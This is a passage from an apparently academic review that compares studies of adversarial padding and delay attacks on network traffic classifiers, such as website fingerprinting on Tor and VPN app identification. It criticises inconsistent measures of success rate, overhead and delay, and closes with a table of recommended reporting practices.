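The results from Liu and colleagues are closest to the original. The blind method succeeded 89.5% of the time against Deep Fingerprinting on Tor traffic, compared with 91.8% in the original, but this was not a replication. They had adapted Deep Fingerprinting to read packet sizes and delays as well as directions, and had it separate tunnelled from ordinary traffic instead of telling 95 sites apart. With only two classes, any misclassified tunnelled flow passes as ordinary traffic, so targeted and untargeted success are the same.

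The study's lowest result, 62.6%, was also against Deep Fingerprinting, but on V2Ray traffic. Its table lists a delay allowance of zero for that test and 6% to 30% for the other five. The spread in results therefore reflects different budgets as well as different classifiers.

Jin and Apostolaki write that PANTS is "2x more likely" than the blind method to find valid examples, but their median success rates are 35.31% for PANTS and 10.31% for the blind method, a ratio of 3.4. The two medians cover different sets of tests because the blind method cannot attack half of their classifiers. The factor of two may come from comparing the methods test by test, but the paper does not explain it.

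The blind method's inability to enforce a limit on a whole flow lowered its score, because flows that exceed the limit count as failures.

Jin and Apostolaki first define a success as a changed prediction, and later in the same paper as a prediction that differs from the true label. Their application classifiers were 77% to 82% accurate on unaltered traffic, so under the second definition about a fifth of the flows would count as successes without any perturbation.

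A stricter goal explains part of the gap between 91.8% and the 15.48% in *NetGuise*. On the same VPN traffic, 31.34% of the blind method's flows were misclassified into any wrong class, about twice the rate under the stricter goal. The validity check may have halved the rate again, because invalid flows counted as failures and only 52.7% of the blind method's flows were valid on average in the whole-window tests. If the share was similar in the causal test, about 60% of the valid flows were misclassified.

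The rest of the gap must come from the other changes, such as the ban on dummy packets, the much shorter flows, the surrogate and the different classifiers. None of the four papers tests these changes one at a time for the blind method, so their individual effects are unknown. The ban is a plausible main cause, since the method worked only by adding dummy packets in the 2021 test on Deep Fingerprinting.

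The blind method never uses later packets, so not knowing them does not explain the difference in success rates. The 15.48% average is lower than the method's 18.6% at 30 packets because the average includes classifiers that classify traffic after fewer packets. With only five packets, the method succeeded 11.3% of the time.

The number of classes in a dataset can also affect targeted success rates. Untargeted rates were almost equal on VPN and mobile traffic, at 31.34% and 30.22%, but the targeted rate was 15.48% on VPN traffic and only 4.11% on mobile traffic. The mobile dataset has more wrong classes, so a misclassified flow is less likely to land in the target class.

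### Overhead is not one quantity

These papers also divide the added data by different things. *NetGuise* divides it by the original data, and Liu and colleagues by all the data sent. If s is the share of all data sent and r the ratio of added to original data, then

r = s / (1 − s)

An s of 20% is an r of 25%, which is a small difference. But 50% becomes 100%, and 90% becomes 900%.

Nasr and colleagues count packets and assume that every page fills the classifier's 5,000-packet window, so 1,000 dummies give 1,000 / 4,000, or 25%.

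The table shows some results on both scales. The 2021 results are converted as if all packets were the same size, which is reasonable for Tor, and using that paper's assumption about page length.

| Test | Success rate | Overhead as printed | Added data / original data | Added data / all data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind method, 20 dummies | 24.2% | 0.04% | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| Blind method, 500 dummies | 91.8% | 11.11% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
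| Blind method, 1,000 dummies | 95.7% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| Blind method in Liu and colleagues, recurrent network, Tor | 93.9% | 38.88% | 63.6% | 38.9% |
| Amoeba, stacked autoencoder, Tor | 89.0% | 64.8% | 184% | 64.8% |
| Blind method in *NetGuise*, causal, VPN | 15.48% (targeted) | 19.80% | 19.8% | 16.5% |

The 0.04% in the first row is probably a misprint. On a common scale, Amoeba's 64.8% is more than seven times the 25% for 1,000 dummies, although the unconverted percentages differ by a factor of only about two and a half. Even after conversion, the 38.88% is not strictly comparable with Amoeba's figure, because Liu and colleagues report the amount Amoeba actually added but, for each baseline, an estimate of the most it was allowed to add.

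Reported overhead also depends on how much of a flow the study measures. *NetGuise* applies its 30% limit to the first 30 packets. One of the flows the researchers replayed had 411 packets and grew from 66,965 to 69,485 bytes. The padding was 3.8% of the flow's original bytes and 7.6% of its application data. A percentage for the first packets can therefore greatly overstate the overhead of a long download, but it equals the total overhead of a connection that ends after 30 packets.

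Even when the percentage increase in traffic is well defined, how much users notice can depend on how full the link already is. The researchers replayed 20 altered flows at once through a 50-megabit-per-second link. When the original traffic filled 75% of the link, the changes raised the load to 93% and no packets were lost. When it filled 100%, the changes raised demand to 124% of capacity, and the link dropped 1.8% of the packets.

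Studies also report delay in different ways. Liu and colleagues divide the added delay by the total time including that delay, whereas *NetGuise* divides it by the original duration. Nasr and colleagues give a mean and standard deviation in milliseconds, which a reader cannot convert to a percentage without knowing how long the flows lasted.

### Flipped labels and lost confidence

An attack success rate usually counts flipped labels. It leaves out how far the scores moved, and this can mislead in both directions.

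Suppose a website classifier gives the correct site a score of 0.41 and the next most likely site 0.38, and a perturbation changes these to 0.39 and 0.40. The classifier now picks the wrong site, so the flow counts as a success, but an observer who keeps the two best guesses still has the correct site on the list. Nasr and colleagues do not report how often the correct site came second, so the 91.8% may include such cases.

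Suppose an observer matching Tor flows has time to investigate only the ten highest-scoring pairs. A genuine pair scores 0.99 and ranks third. A few small delays lower its score to 0.95, and 40 unrelated pairs now rank above it. The perturbation has worked in practice, because the observer won't investigate that pair. But it counts as a failure if success means changing the label at a threshold of 0.5, since the score is still above the threshold.

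The right measure of success depends on what the observer does with the classifier's output. If a network operator uses only the label to send each flow down a fast or slow path, a perturbation has to change the label to have any effect. If an observer ranks flows or acts only on high scores, lowering the classifier's confidence can be enough. The true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate partly measures this effect, but only at one threshold. A plot of the scores before and after perturbation would let readers apply their own threshold.

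Liu and colleagues published the classifier's scores for Amoeba's perturbed flows but not for the blind method's. The classifier could have confidently misclassified the flows behind the blind method's 62.6% to 93.9% success rates, or those flows could have barely crossed the decision boundary, in which case a stricter threshold would block them.

Papers also sometimes compare success rates directly with falls in accuracy, which are a different measure. Nasr and colleagues write that Mockingbird reduces Deep Fingerprinting's accuracy by 59.8%, compared with 91.8% for their own method. But the 91.8% is a success rate. Their method lowered accuracy from 92% to 8.2%, a drop of 83.8 points. Its advantage over Mockingbird is therefore 24 points instead of 32, before accounting for the fact that Mockingbird was tested against a retrained observer.

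### What an average can hide

For some pairs of sites, the blind method with 500 dummies could disguise every visit to one site as a visit to the other. For the hardest pair, it succeeded in 0.1% of visits, and using 2,000 dummies raised that rate to only 35.4%. A user who needs to make traffic look like a visit to one particular site would learn little from the overall average.

An average over classifiers and tasks can differ greatly from the result for a single classifier. The blind method's median success rate in the tests by Jin and Apostolaki was 10.31%, but against the transformer that identifies mobile applications, it reached between 43.89% and 54.25% in repeated runs of the same test. With a spread of ten points, a single run could make one classifier appear safer than another by chance. Across all the tests, the standard deviation between runs averaged 2.61 points for the blind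 method and 0.77 for PANTS.

Unless a study also tests random changes, some of the damage it attributes to a method may be damage that any noise would cause. Random jitter accounted for half of the damage in one of the 2021 timing tests, but Nasr and colleagues ran no such comparison for dummy packets. Their test of the defence that votes over noisy copies provides some indirect evidence that Deep Fingerprinting tolerates random changes, since they could flip 125 random packet directions in each copy before the vote became less accurate than the original model. But random insertions might do more harm because they also shift the later packets.

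*NetGuise* includes a random baseline. In the whole-window test on VPN traffic, random padding and delay caused 11.0% of flows to be misclassified, compared with 31.8% for the blind method. Random changes therefore achieved about a third of the blind method's untargeted success rate without any optimisation. For targeted success, they achieved only about a fifth (3.8% compared with 18.5%), because random changes seldom push a flow into one particular class.

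### What to report

| A study should report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Targeted and untargeted success, with the number of classes | The stricter goal halved the blind method's result on VPN traffic |
| The classifier's error rate on unaltered flows | Some success rates include these errors |
| Permitted changes, flow length and the point of decision | A method may lose its main tool or most of the packets it could change |
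| The perturber's access to the classifier and to later packets | White-box and whole-flow results are upper limits for many real perturbers |
| The share of valid flows, and how invalid ones count | Counting them as failures can halve the result |
| Extra bytes / original bytes, and added delay / original duration, for the whole flow | One padding cost can appear as 65% or 184% |
| Scores before and after, or true positives at a stated false positive rate | Flipped labels do not show lost confidence |
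| Random changes within the same limits | They separate optimisation from noise |
| The easiest and hardest classes, and the spread over repeated runs | An average can hide a site or classifier that the method barely affects |
| The result after the observer retrains | Success against a fixed classifier may not last |
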